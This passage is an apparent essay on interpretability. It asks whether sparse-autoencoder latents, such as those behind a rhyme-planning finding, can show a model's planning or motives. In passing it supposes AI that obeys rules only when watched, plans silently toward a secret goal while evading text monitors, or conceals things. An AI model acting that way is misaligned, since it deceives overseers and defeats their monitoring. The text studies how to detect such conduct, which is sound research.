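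On this view, the reasoning latents suggested hypotheses that further tests rejected, which isn't a failure of SAEs. Peng and colleagues count the rhyme study as a success because it would have been hard to predict that "rabbit" would appear at the line break. They also point out that the latent had to be precise. A latent that responded to all animals couldn't have been used to distinguish planning from improvisation.

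But the comparison with headlines fails for the rhyme study. Readers can tell whether a headline mentions a protest, but they can't tell from the text whether the model is planning at a line break. Peng and colleagues suggest checking whether a supposed addition latent is active during addition, which would support its label but wouldn't show that the model uses it to add. The researchers who studied Haiku had to intervene on the model to confirm what they had inferred from the latents.

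A model's motives are even harder to establish. A model that always follows a rule and one that follows it only when it expects someone to check can give the same answers in every test. Labelling their outputs wouldn't distinguish them, so assurance about motives seems to require knowing how a model arrives at its answers. Hanna and Ameisen likewise argue that a claim about hidden planning is a claim about a mechanism and needs causal evidence, partly because a model that plans silently could pursue a secret goal without alerting anyone who monitors its text.

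Assurance also requires ruling things out, which searching for latents does badly. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) looked for latents that could reveal planning in code and recipes, as latents for groups of rhyming words do in verse. It found no suitable ones but concludes that the models may still plan in these areas in a form the latents don't capture. Similarly, failing to find a latent for concealment is weak evidence that a model conceals nothing.

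Asking for a mechanism is reasonable, but nobody can yet supply one for a motive. Hanna and Ameisen describe tracing latents in large models as a significant technical challenge, and few large models have public transcoders. A hidden goal may also have no single word, like "rabbit", from which to start tracing. They propose tracing back from a broader action instead, such as a refusal or a piece of advice. Until that works, an active "strategic manipulation" latent is a good reason to examine a model's behavior but does not establish its motive.
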